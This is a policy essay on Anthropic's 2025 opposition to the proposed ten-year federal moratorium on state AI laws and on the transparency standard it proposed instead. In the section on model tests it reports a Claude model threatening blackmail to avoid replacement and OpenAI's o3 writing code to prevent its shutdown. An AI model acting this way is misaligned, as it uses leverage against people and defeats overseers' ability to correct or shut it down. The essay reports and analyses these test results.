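# Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws

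## The ten-year moratorium and Anthropic's record on regulation before it

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic lobbied against the clause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* for a federal transparency standard instead, which would legally require companies that train the most capable models to publish how they test for severe risks and reduce them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Anthropic later endorsed a California safety law, SB 53, and White House officials accused the company of seeking rules that would burden its competitors.

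Even so, Anthropic did not oppose federal control over AI law. Seven months before the House vote, it had written that a federal law could override state laws, and it belonged to a trade group that asked the White House for a separate moratorium.

### Preemption without a federal rule

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same matter. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, this can happen because the two laws conflict, because Congress intends to be the only regulator in a field, or because a federal statute expressly bars states from acting. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explains that the moratorium was of the last kind, known as express preemption. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer, who works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, both supported the moratorium.

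When Congress preempts state laws, it usually replaces them with a federal rule. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a June 2025 investigation of the lobbying behind the moratorium, gives the national food labelling standards of 1990 as an example. According to the investigation, overriding state laws without replacing them is something Congress "has never really done before".

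Congress had blocked state rules before without writing a new regime to replace them. Frazier and Thierer point to the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which forbade state rules that keep anyone from offering a telecommunications service, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from levying discriminatory taxes on online commerce. But both laws were much narrower than the moratorium. The 1998 act blocked certain taxes, and the Federal Communications Commission already regulated telecommunications companies. The 2025 clause covered nearly all uses of AI, which had no federal regulator. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, later wrote that the provision would have nearly eliminated targeted state AI regulation "and replaced it with nothing".

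Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired a House task force on AI, was one of the moratorium's main champions. Yet in February 2025 he told a technology conference that "We can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete. Three months later he was backing a bill that would preempt state AI laws without federal rules to replace them.

### What the House text barred

The moratorium was subsection (c) of section 43201 in the U.S. House's *HR 1*, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". The rest of the section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. The money gave the moratorium some connection to the budget, which it needed because Republicans were moving the bill through reconciliation, the procedure that lets budget measures pass the Senate with a simple majority. One supporter, Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance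 Institute, described the moratorium as a narrow way to make sure the government spent the $500 million well, but nothing in its wording limits it to systems the government buys.

The moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but those laws could not have been enforced until 2035. The bar also covered existing laws. An earlier committee draft, quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, did not mention interstate commerce. Adding that phrase probably narrowed the moratorium. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a law-by-law analysis for the advocacy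 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought a California statute on how state agencies use generative AI would likely survive because it did not regulate AI in interstate commerce.

The moratorium defined its terms broadly. The House took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from a 2020 statute, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. An automated decision system did not have to involve AI. The term covered any computational process derived from statistical modelling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision, which includes ordinary credit scoring.

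Against this the House set a "rule of construction" that let some laws through. A law could stay in force if:

- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that AI was easier to adopt;
- it imposed no substantive requirement on AI (the text lists design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and taxes, among others), unless federal law imposed the requirement, or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on other systems with comparable functions; *and*
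- it charged no fee or bond, unless the charge was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

Apart from these, states could go on enforcing any provision whose violation carried a criminal penalty.

The italics on "and" are not in the bill, but commentators read the word differently. Frazier and Thierer present the conditions as separate exceptions, any one of which would exempt a law. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union thought a law had to meet all of them, since that is what "and" ordinarily means. *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected his reading and seven others the day after the House vote. If Venzke was right, the other exceptions could protect a state law only if it was a law for promoting AI. He added that the House had revised other parts of the clause but kept this word, so a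 court might not treat it as a mistake.

### A disclosure law and a fraud law

A state law of the kind Anthropic wanted Congress to pass requires every company that trains the most capable models to publish a safety framework explaining how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Companies that don't comply face a civil fine.

The law plainly regulates AI models, so it falls under the ban. Its purpose is not to speed up the adoption of AI. It imposes a documentation requirement that no federal law imposes, and it is not generally applicable because it singles out AI. It would therefore have been unenforceable on any reading of "and". Haykel reached the same conclusion about two real bills on frontier models: California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act, then before the legislature.

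The House text exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, so a state could have kept its disclosure law by making the failure to publish a crime. The moratorium would then have pushed states toward harsher laws than the ones it blocked. The Senate's first draft dropped the criminal exception.

A company might use a chatbot to lie about what it sells, violating a general fraud statute that does not mention AI. If the state prosecutes the fraud as a crime, the criminal exception applies and the case goes ahead. A civil suit by the state's attorney general is less certain to go ahead, because that depends on two questions of interpretation.

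One question is whether a fraud statute "regulates" AI. Chilson thought a law does so only if it singles AI out, so the ban would not cover the statute. Venzke replied that speed limits regulate cars and scooters without naming either. If Venzke was right, the ban covers the fraud statute unless an exception applies. The statute treats false claims by a chatbot the same way as false claims in a salesman's brochure, and it charges no fee, but it was not passed to promote AI. It is therefore exempt if meeting any one of the exception's conditions is enough, but not if the "and" joining them means a law must meet them all.

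The civil statute would probably have survived. Courts presume that Congress does not displace the ordinary powers of the states unless it makes that purpose clear, and the clause's sponsors insisted that they did not intend to override general consumer law. One House member told critics at a hearing to read the bill. Still, a company sued under the statute would have had a credible argument that the clause blocked the suit, and states would have waited some years to learn whether courts accepted it.

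Many laws fell between these two cases. An Illinois statute forbids employers to use AI in hiring where it leads to discrimination, and Haykel rated it likely to be preempted. He rated preemption as possible for a Texas privacy law that lets people opt out of automated profiling. A general law survived if it treated AI like other systems with "comparable functions", but Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports objected that realistic deepfakes or self-driving cars may have no comparable system. The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the provision would preempt more than 200 state laws. That figure is best read as an order of magnitude, because much depended on wording that nobody had litigated.

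### From a think-tank post to the House bill

Obsolete traces the idea to *Getting AI policy right through a learning period moratorium*, a post by Thierer that the R Street Institute published in May 2024. More than 700 AI proposals were pending in Congress and the states, and Thierer wanted Congress to pause regulation so that industry could experiment and lawmakers could find out which problems were real. His models were the 1998 internet tax law and a 2004 act that limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

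The House changed this idea considerably. Thierer had proposed restraining the federal government as well as the states, by blocking new federal AI agencies and licensing schemes, but the House clause put no limits on the federal government. It also stopped existing state regulations, not just new ones, which were the subject of Thierer's post. And it had no carve-outs for fields that states traditionally govern, though Thierer had conceded that any preemption would need them, naming education, insurance and law enforcement. *State AI Laws Survive the One Big Beautiful Bill*, by the lawyers Copeland and Krawiec (2025), lists among the rules at risk a Colorado regulation that requires life insurers to guard against unfair discrimination by their predictive models.

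The idea gained corporate support in early 2025, when the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* reports more than 8,000 submissions (Lima-Strong, 2025). OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, with relief from "overly burdensome state laws" (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) described this as a framework that would set no rules and give companies a single "front door" to the government. Google wanted the federal government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", as quoted by TechTarget, and replace it with a national framework. Meta asked for preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", and Andreessen Horowitz asked for a federal law against state restrictions on model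 development. Amazon complained of a patchwork of state rules but stopped short of asking for preemption.

Warnings about a "patchwork" of state laws were backed by large bill counts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 pending state bills at the end of March, and Frazier and Thierer put the year's total, including federal bills, above 1,000 by the end of May. These counts are of introduced bills, and most bills never become law. In September, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that only Colorado had passed a sweeping AI law with extensive duties for developers, that other states had so far declined to follow, and that the few states debating rules for developers were mostly considering transparency. It also thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development. The industry therefore had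 a fair argument for a national rule on frontier models, but a weaker one for treating the existing state laws as an emergency.

On April 3, Thierer took the proposal to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would write the moratorium. He suggested to its privacy working group that a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, and gave SB 1047 as an example (Thierer 2025, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Five weeks later, the committee published the text of its moratorium. Brown and O'Brien reported that it surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments (2025, *Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI*). The committee approved it on May 14, and the House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22 (Law360,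 *Loophole To Budget Bill's AI Rule May Complicate Tech Regs*).

It is harder to say who pushed it that far. A political consultant who advised the clause's opponents told Obsolete that technology companies already facing state bills had coordinated the effort. A technology lobbyist who also opposed the moratorium called it a "fluke" that came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, and said the bigger companies wanted the same thing but worried about looking greedy. Both sources were anonymous and on the side that was losing at the time. The written requests fit parts of each account. Several of the largest companies did ask for preemption, but none of the requests that Obsolete quotes went as far as a flat ten-year bar on enforcing nearly every kind of state AI law.

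Obernolte promoted the clause in the House, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, took it up in the Senate. A group that Meta had funded with tens of millions of dollars bought advertising for it. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported it, and its chief policy officer, Bradley (2025), used Thierer's phrase in calling for a "national learning period". At least one prominent Democrat, Jared Polis, the governor who had signed Colorado's AI law with misgivings, backed the moratorium through a spokesman, as IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* reported.

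### Anthropic's positions in 2024 and early 2025

Anthropic became more favourable to SB 1047, the bill Thierer cited as the kind of law to prevent, after it was amended. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote the bill to make the largest AI developers adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In July 2024 Anthropic told the California legislature in a letter that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It objected to letting the state penalise developers over their precautions before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new state agency for frontier models. Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic was not certain of this. This was not quite an endorsement, but it was more favourable than the position of OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed the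 bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

A month after the veto, Anthropic set out what it wanted instead in *The case for targeted regulation*. It said governments should act within eighteen months because AI was progressing quickly. The best score on a test of real programming problems had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year, and Anthropic expected skill at cyberattacks and biology to keep climbing in a similar way. It proposed modeling the law on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since September 2023, which requires the company to add safety and security measures when a model crosses defined capability thresholds. Anthropic wanted legislators to require every frontier developer to publish such a policy, along with risk evaluations for each new generation of models, and to create a way to check that these statements were true. Because a company could simply declare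 very weak practices, Anthropic thought the law should also give companies a reason to adopt good ones. It also wanted the law to stay simple.

Addressing state regulation in a question-and-answer section, Anthropic wrote that federal legislation would be ideal because it would be uniform, could draw on the government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity, and would strengthen the US position abroad. But Anthropic worried that Congress would be too slow, so it wanted to pursue federal and state regulation at the same time, with "state regulation serving as a backstop if necessary". It added that federal regulation "could also serve to pre-empt state regulation."

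Taken together, those two remarks treat state law as a substitute for a federal law that might not come in time, and they let Congress override state law once the federal law exists. The House clause would have blocked state laws before there was a federal law to replace them. Anthropic could therefore welcome preemption and still oppose the moratorium in 2025 without changing its view of October 2024. The post also counts against seeing Anthropic as a defender of states' rights, because the company's interest in state laws was practical and it said nothing in favour of fifty different approaches.

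Anthropic then said nothing about preemption or state AI laws in its ten-page submission to the White House of March 6 (Anthropic, 2025). It asked for federal testing of powerful models for national security risks, tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI companies, and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. It mentioned state and local governments only as bodies that might issue building permits faster. Its tone on regulation was softer than in October. It said companies should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of such risks emerged, but it proposed finding ways to "encourage" companies to share information, whereas in the earlier post it had wanted to require disclosure.

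In March 2025, Anthropic neither joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in asking the White House for preemption of state AI laws nor objected to their doing so. The White House had asked for federal priorities, which could explain Anthropic's silence, but the other three companies still raised preemption in their responses. The administration had by then made clear that it disliked AI regulation, and Anthropic was probably choosing its topics with that in mind.

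TechNet, a trade group whose members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, did propose a moratorium. Its submission said the federal government should "look to impose a moratorium" on state legislation about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted". Obsolete, which found the passage, notes that Microsoft was not a member. Trade groups file on behalf of many companies, so membership does not prove that Anthropic wanted the moratorium or had any part in proposing it. TechNet's version was also milder than the House's, because it applied only to frontier models and would end when national standards were adopted. But frontier models were the one area where Anthropic had asked for legislation. State law was meant to be a backstop in case Congress failed to act, and TechNet's proposal would have suspended it until Congress did.

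## The case Anthropic made against the moratorium, May and June 2025

Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium became public through a leak on May 30, eight days after the House vote. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, reported for the news site Semafor that the company had been lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill that would preempt state AI laws. He attributed this to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Another unnamed source described irritation at the White House. Anthropic declined to comment.

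Albergotti did not report which members Anthropic had approached or what it had told them. He also did not make clear whether the company wanted them to reject the whole budget bill, as his headline implies, or only the AI clause. A week later Amodei attacked only the clause and praised other parts of the administration's AI policy, so Anthropic probably wanted them to reject only the clause.

A federal *Lobbying Report* (2025), which Rachel Appleton signed on August 1, lists the "provisions related to artificial intelligence" in HR 1 among the subjects on which she and three colleagues lobbied Congress and the White House. One of the three was Mary Croghan, whom Albergotti names as an Anthropic lobbyist. Lobbyists do not have to disclose which side they took, so the filing is evidence that they worked on the clause but not that they opposed it.

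Albergotti doubted that the lobbying would make much difference. He thought the clause already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts, and that Anthropic would have done better to try to influence the president's executive orders. But he thought the company might benefit in the long run, because AI researchers might prefer an employer they considered principled and the next president might be friendlier.

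The moratorium faced a serious constitutional objection, but nobody could be sure that the courts would accept it. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The legal journal Just Security argued that the moratorium had the same defect, because it regulated no private conduct and had no federal framework behind it. A court could have disagreed. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 also forbids states to enforce certain laws, and the Supreme Court accepts it because it gives airlines a right to set their own fares and routes. Judges might have found a similar right for AI companies in the moratorium. A lawsuit would also have taken years, so opponents had good reason not to rely on the courts.

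### What Amodei argued and what he conceded

On June 5, while the moratorium was before the Senate, Amodei published a guest essay in the *New York Times* titled "Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook". He called the motives behind the moratorium "understandable", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*. Its supporters wanted to avoid inconsistent state laws that might burden companies or weaken the United States against China. He wanted state laws to be narrow and not "overly prescriptive or burdensome", and he thought a national standard should override them once it existed. He also backed the administration's limits on chip exports to China and its efforts to build AI infrastructure faster.

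He argued that AI was changing so fast that nobody could know what rules it would need in ten years. He said developers' tests had already found dangerous behaviour and abilities in their models. The public learned of these results largely because companies chose to publish them, and companies might stop as commercial pressure grew, so he wanted the law to require publication. If Congress had no plan to pass such a law and the states were not allowed to, the country would have, in his words, "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

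That last phrase overstated the reach of the House text, which let states keep enforcing many general laws, but it was accurate about the disclosure laws that interested Amodei.

Amodei's reasons differed from those of most other opponents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes his essay beside statements from groups including the Teamsters union, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Most of the others wrote about harms already happening, such as pornographic deepfakes and discrimination by algorithms, while Amodei wrote mainly about what the next few generations of models might be able to do.

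### Ten years of fast change

Amodei believed that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Readers who found this far-fetched had less reason to accept his conclusion. But Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, argues from history against long freezes, without relying on any forecast about AI.

One of Charlie Bullock's examples is electricity, which first reached American homes in the 1880s. Cities regulated it at first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on sales across state lines, Congress divided authority over electricity sales between the federal government and the states. Bullock argues that nobody could have drawn that division five or ten years after the technology appeared. He wrote when ChatGPT was not quite three years old, and he thinks even three years may be too long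 to block a category of state AI law.

Fast change is also an argument against regulating early. This was Thierer's reasoning for a "learning period", and Bullock accepts that premature rules can lock an industry into a bad path. Thierer and Amodei both thought lawmakers could not see far ahead, so their dispute was partly about which mistake would be easier to correct. A state legislature can repeal a bad law in its next session, whereas ending the moratorium early would have taken another act of Congress. A duty to publish also depends less on predicting the technology than a rule about how to build it does, so it carries less risk of lock-in. This argument supports the disclosure laws Amodei wanted, but not everything else the moratorium would have blocked.

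Events since then have supported his view of the pace. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, when the moratorium would still have had more than nine years to run. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented. He describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI.

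In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that evidence of AI-assisted bioterrorism could, within the year, justify a law forcing companies to use classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. He preferred a federal law but wanted a state to act if the federal government would not. The moratorium would have ruled out such a state law until 2035.

### The model tests and voluntary disclosure

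Amodei opened his essay with a test of Anthropic's newest model. In the test, the model had access to a user's emails and learned that a newer model would soon replace it. It threatened to tell the user's wife about his affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Amodei added two examples from other companies. OpenAI's o3 had written code to prevent its own shutdown, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025). Google had said that its Gemini model was approaching the ability to help people carry out cyberattacks.

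Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, called the blackmail test "very contrived" in Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, a reply to the essay. He said people can simply turn an AI system off without asking it. He was right that the test was artificial, and it does not measure how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. However, Amodei compared such tests to wind tunnels, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Engineers use them to put an aircraft under unusual stress and find defects before it carries passengers.

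Amodei's case for disclosure holds even if the blackmail scenario is unrealistic, because it requires only that developers learn things about their models that matter to the public and that outsiders can't easily find out. Google's warning is better evidence of this than the blackmail test, because it concerned what people could do with the model. Mittelsteadt agreed that the cyber danger was real, though he pointed out that the same skill helps defenders find and patch weaknesses. He called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go" but disagreed with Amodei about letting states require transparency.

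Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety frameworks and giving independent researchers access to their models, although no federal law required it. Amodei worried that this could change when disclosure became commercially inconvenient. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* argued that companies were already becoming less transparent, even as Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons.

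Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, gave another example in a July 2025 speech, printed in Capitol Weekly's *Senator Scott Wiener* (2025). He said that all the large labs had publicly promised to evaluate their models for safety, but that he met a lot of opposition when he put that duty into a bill. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company can intend to keep its promise and still object to the penalties in a particular bill, as Anthropic did in 2024.

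Amodei has since said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder to bear (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). A company under that pressure might publish less if its rivals did, and legally requiring all of them to publish would remove much of the temptation.

### The patchwork and small firms

The moratorium's supporters thought differing state laws did more harm than good. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, was still making this argument at a House hearing in September, after the moratorium had failed. Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) reports him saying that the country could not produce the next generation of AI with "a patchwork of conflicting state laws".

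Mittelsteadt applied the objection to the state transparency laws Amodei favoured. He told Reason that fifty such laws would be burdensome and could "actually make models less legible". Fifty reports written to different specifications would indeed be harder to compare than one. Amodei answered that state laws should resemble each other and later give way to a federal law, but he could not make fifty legislatures follow a common model.

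Chilson, the moratorium supporter from the Abundance Institute, thought Amodei had misdescribed what states were doing. He wrote that leading state proposals included audits, assessments of algorithms and sometimes criminal penalties, so the choice was between a federal law limited to transparency and much more intrusive state laws. The Senate did not have that choice, because the moratorium contained no federal transparency law. But Chilson had found a gap in Amodei's position. Amodei wanted states to pass narrow disclosure laws, but defeating the moratorium also left them free to pass any other kind of AI law.

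In December 2025 Tennessee legislators introduced the kind of bill Chilson feared, one that would make it an offence to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support. When Patel asked about it, Amodei called it "dumb" and said Anthropic did not support it. But he thought opposing the moratorium had done more good than harm, because the alternative was ten years with no state rules and no federal plan. He added that the vast majority of state bills never pass, and that officials often interpret bad laws in less harmful ways.

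The first of these two replies is mostly right. Albergotti reported that 100 of the 600 AI bills in 2024 became law. That is still a large number, and Rogelberg reports that 38 states adopted AI measures in 2025. But the number of laws is a poor measure of the burden they impose. In November 2025, Bullock judged that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers or businesses using AI. Colorado's much-criticised law had not yet taken effect, so the worst fears about state regulation remained untested.

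Amodei's point about lenient enforcement is less convincing. A company cannot plan its business on the hope that a prosecutor will ignore the law. Amodei conceded that laws against real dangers can be enforced just as leniently.

Small companies have fewer lawyers to deal with state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz, which publishes as a16z, argues that startups and open-source developers can't easily keep their products out of one state or pass the costs on to customers. The firm invests in startups, so it has an interest in the argument, but the difficulty is real. Anthropic, then worth $60 billion, could absorb compliance costs that would put a ten-person company out of business. Reason went further and accused Amodei of wanting regulation because it would hold back competitors.

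How far the objection applies depends on the law. A law limited to the largest developers, as SB 1047 was, does not apply to small startups. State laws on hiring, pricing or insurance do apply to small businesses, and Amodei did not defend those. If small firms were the main concern, Congress could have exempted only them from state AI laws, but the moratorium gave Google and Meta the same relief.

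The firm's constitutional argument also weakens its case for a moratorium. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, states may not excessively burden interstate commerce, and a16z thinks many state AI bills risk doing so. If that is right, companies could already challenge the most burdensome laws in court. But few startups can afford to sue a state, so the doctrine would help them mainly when a larger company or a trade group sued.

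### Competition with China

In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Frazier warned that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall American AI development while rival countries used their laws and resources to support theirs. Amodei did not dispute the goal of winning that competition. He wrote that the government should be able to both "beat China" and make AI safe, and that transparency would help with both. He emphasized chips more than state law, complaining in his interview with Patel that the United States was still selling advanced chips to China because so much money was at stake.

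In a letter about the moratorium, California House Democrats rejected arguments like Frazier's, calling it misguided to think that state safeguards would make the country lose its lead. They argued that sensible rules could strengthen that lead. Little evidence supported either prediction in 2025. If the state laws in force barely burdened developers, as Bullock found, they could hardly have slowed the country down, but they also could not be evidence that regulation helps.

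The argument from China is strongest for laws on frontier models. If one large state forced developers to delay their best models, the delay would affect the whole country, including the military. Anthropic made a similar point in October 2024, when it cited America's position abroad as a reason to prefer federal law. But the moratorium went far beyond frontier models. It would have covered state rules on landlords who use algorithms to set rents, as the research group Data & Society objected, and laws against deepfake revenge porn, as Wiener noted in Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026). It is hard to see how suspending those laws would help the United States stay ahead of China.

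Mittelsteadt objected that American law will not stop someone abroad from building a dangerous system, and that American rules might hinder people who want to use AI for defence. The first point is true of every domestic safety law, and Americans would learn nothing about Chinese models from a disclosure rule. The second is a good objection to restrictions on using AI, but it is weaker against a duty to publish test results, because defenders could still use the models.

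### Would a freeze bring a federal law closer?

Amodei's conclusion depended on a guess about how soon Congress would pass a federal law. If one was coming soon, the moratorium would have left only a short gap, and the states would have lost little. Supporters said they intended the gap to be short. In NOTUS's *House Republicans Want to Block States From Regulating AI*, Republicans argue that Congress needed time to write a comprehensive law. Obernolte expected that law well before the moratorium ended: "I hope it’s months, not years."

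The text did not reflect that hope. Unlike TechNet's version, the moratorium would not have ended once national standards existed. It also went against Obernolte's own warning about preempting "something with nothing", a warning similar to Amodei's argument in June.

He later explained the difference by saying, at a conference in February 2026, that the clause was "a messaging amendment" meant to start a conversation. He said he had never expected it to get out of committee and was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). This may be how he remembers it, but the clause would have had legal force from the day of enactment, and he had defended it in public. He now wanted preemption and federal rules in the same bill. Briefly's *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI* quotes him as saying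 that without a federal framework "you're saying that there's no regulation", and reports that he didn't blame people for being uncomfortable with that.

Bullock argues that a moratorium would have made a federal law less likely, because supporters of preemption would no longer have had to bargain for it. An ordinary bill needs sixty votes in the Senate, which in late 2025 meant winning over seven Democrats, who could demand federal safety rules in return. If the moratorium had passed through reconciliation, Republicans and the industry would have gotten preemption without those votes and would have had little reason to accept federal rules later. Congress would also have lost a chance to learn from the states which rules work and which merely get in the way.

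One argument for the moratorium is that a national rule is easier to write before fifty states have their own rules to defend. Once a state has its own law, its representatives may resist a federal law that would replace it. The Markup (2025) notes that Congress considered a privacy bill in 2024 that targeted protections Californians already had. A freeze might prevent that kind of conflict.

Wiener also used privacy as his example, but drew the opposite lesson. In July 2025 he pointed out that Congress still had no general data privacy law, no net neutrality law and no law on social media. He said he would have preferred federal action on AI but did not believe it would happen. Collin Walke, who worked for years on a privacy law in the Oklahoma legislature, told IAPP he had argued there that the state had to act because Congress would not. State lawmakers made a similar prediction about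 AI in an open letter, which the digital rights group EFF quoted in arguing against the moratorium.

The history of privacy law supports Amodei more than it supports Bullock. Congress has gone many years without passing a general privacy law, so a ten-year freeze could easily have meant ten years with no rules for frontier developers. But California and other states were free to pass privacy laws throughout that time and Congress still did not act, so state laws do not reliably push it to pass a federal one.

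The pressure seems to have worked better on AI, at least in producing proposals. By September 2025 House Republicans were considering a federal response because dozens of states were going ahead with their own laws. In November Bullock observed that a growing number of politicians had given up on preempting state laws without setting federal rules. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was open to preemption in December but wanted a reasonable federal standard first. State law "can’t simply be replaced with nothing", he said in Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

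Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then wrote a bill together. They announced it on June 4, 2026, almost exactly a year after Amodei's essay (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it preempted so many state laws that it would do more harm than good.

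This is roughly what Bullock's account of the bargaining would predict. After supporters of preemption failed to get it without conceding anything, some began to offer federal rules in exchange. Other things had changed too, including the alarm over Mythos, and Obernolte might have written such a bill even if the moratorium had passed. But in June 2025, as Amodei later told Patel, there was "no actual proposal on the table", and senators were being asked to suspend state laws for ten years on the promise that a federal proposal would follow.

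## The federal transparency standard Anthropic proposed instead

According to The Hill and CryptoSlate, the transparency standard in Amodei's June 5 essay would require developers of the most capable models to adopt policies for testing them and publish those policies online. Developers would also have to publish the steps they planned to take against the risks they found and their criteria for releasing a model. Before a release, they would have to disclose what they had done, in light of the test results, to make the model safe.

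Amodei argued that if companies published what they knew, Congress could follow the technology and decide what further law, if any, the country needed.

Amodei would allow narrow state disclosure laws until a federal standard replaced them. These laws would impose duties similar to the federal ones, so a company that had complied with one would already have done much of the work of meeting the federal standard. He wrote only about replacing these disclosure laws, which was far less preemption than the moratorium's supporters wanted.

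### The July 2025 proposal

On July 7, six days after the Senate struck the moratorium, Anthropic published a fuller version of the proposal sketched in the essay. It appeared in a two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, and a post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The company meant the proposal to work as federal, state or international law.

The standard would identify frontier developers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue and research spending. Startups would be exempt. Anthropic suggested example thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It invited startups to comment on the figures and wanted lawmakers to review them periodically.

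The spending figure matters because a company can train a powerful model without selling anything, and a revenue threshold alone would not cover it. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a rival draft of a federal transparency law, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence.

Every covered company would need a safety framework, which Anthropic called a "Secure Development Framework". The document would have to:

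- name the models it applies to;
- describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including its standards, capability tests and safeguards;
- explain how the company can change the document;
- name a corporate officer responsible for it; *and*
- describe how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation.

Before releasing a model, the company would have to confirm separately that it had put the framework into practice. It would also have to keep copies of each version of the framework for at least five years.

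In the proposed standard, "catastrophic risks" covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that cause significant harm by acting on their own against the intentions of their developers and users. The term did not cover people using a model for cyberattacks, although a month earlier Amodei had cited Google's warning about that risk. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for mandatory testing did list offensive cyber operations.

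The company would post its safety framework on its website and certify that it was complying with it. With each new model, it would publish a system card summarising how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it applied. It could leave out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would endanger the public or the model's security, but it would have to identify each omission and briefly justify it.

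The proposal would prohibit a company from making intentionally false or materially misleading statements about whether it was following its framework. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, and the company would have thirty days to correct a violation. The outline did not specify the size of the penalties. Anthropic expected the ban on lying to protect whistleblowers too, because existing protections could then apply to an employee who reported the lie. *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025), from the newsletter Last Week in AI Policy, called the proposal "very light on detail" and noted that this was deliberate.

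### Claude Opus 4 as a test case

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the model in Amodei's blackmail example, in May 2025, when no such law existed. If the July proposal had been in force, Anthropic would have been well above the revenue threshold and would have had to publish a safety framework before the release. It had already published one, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

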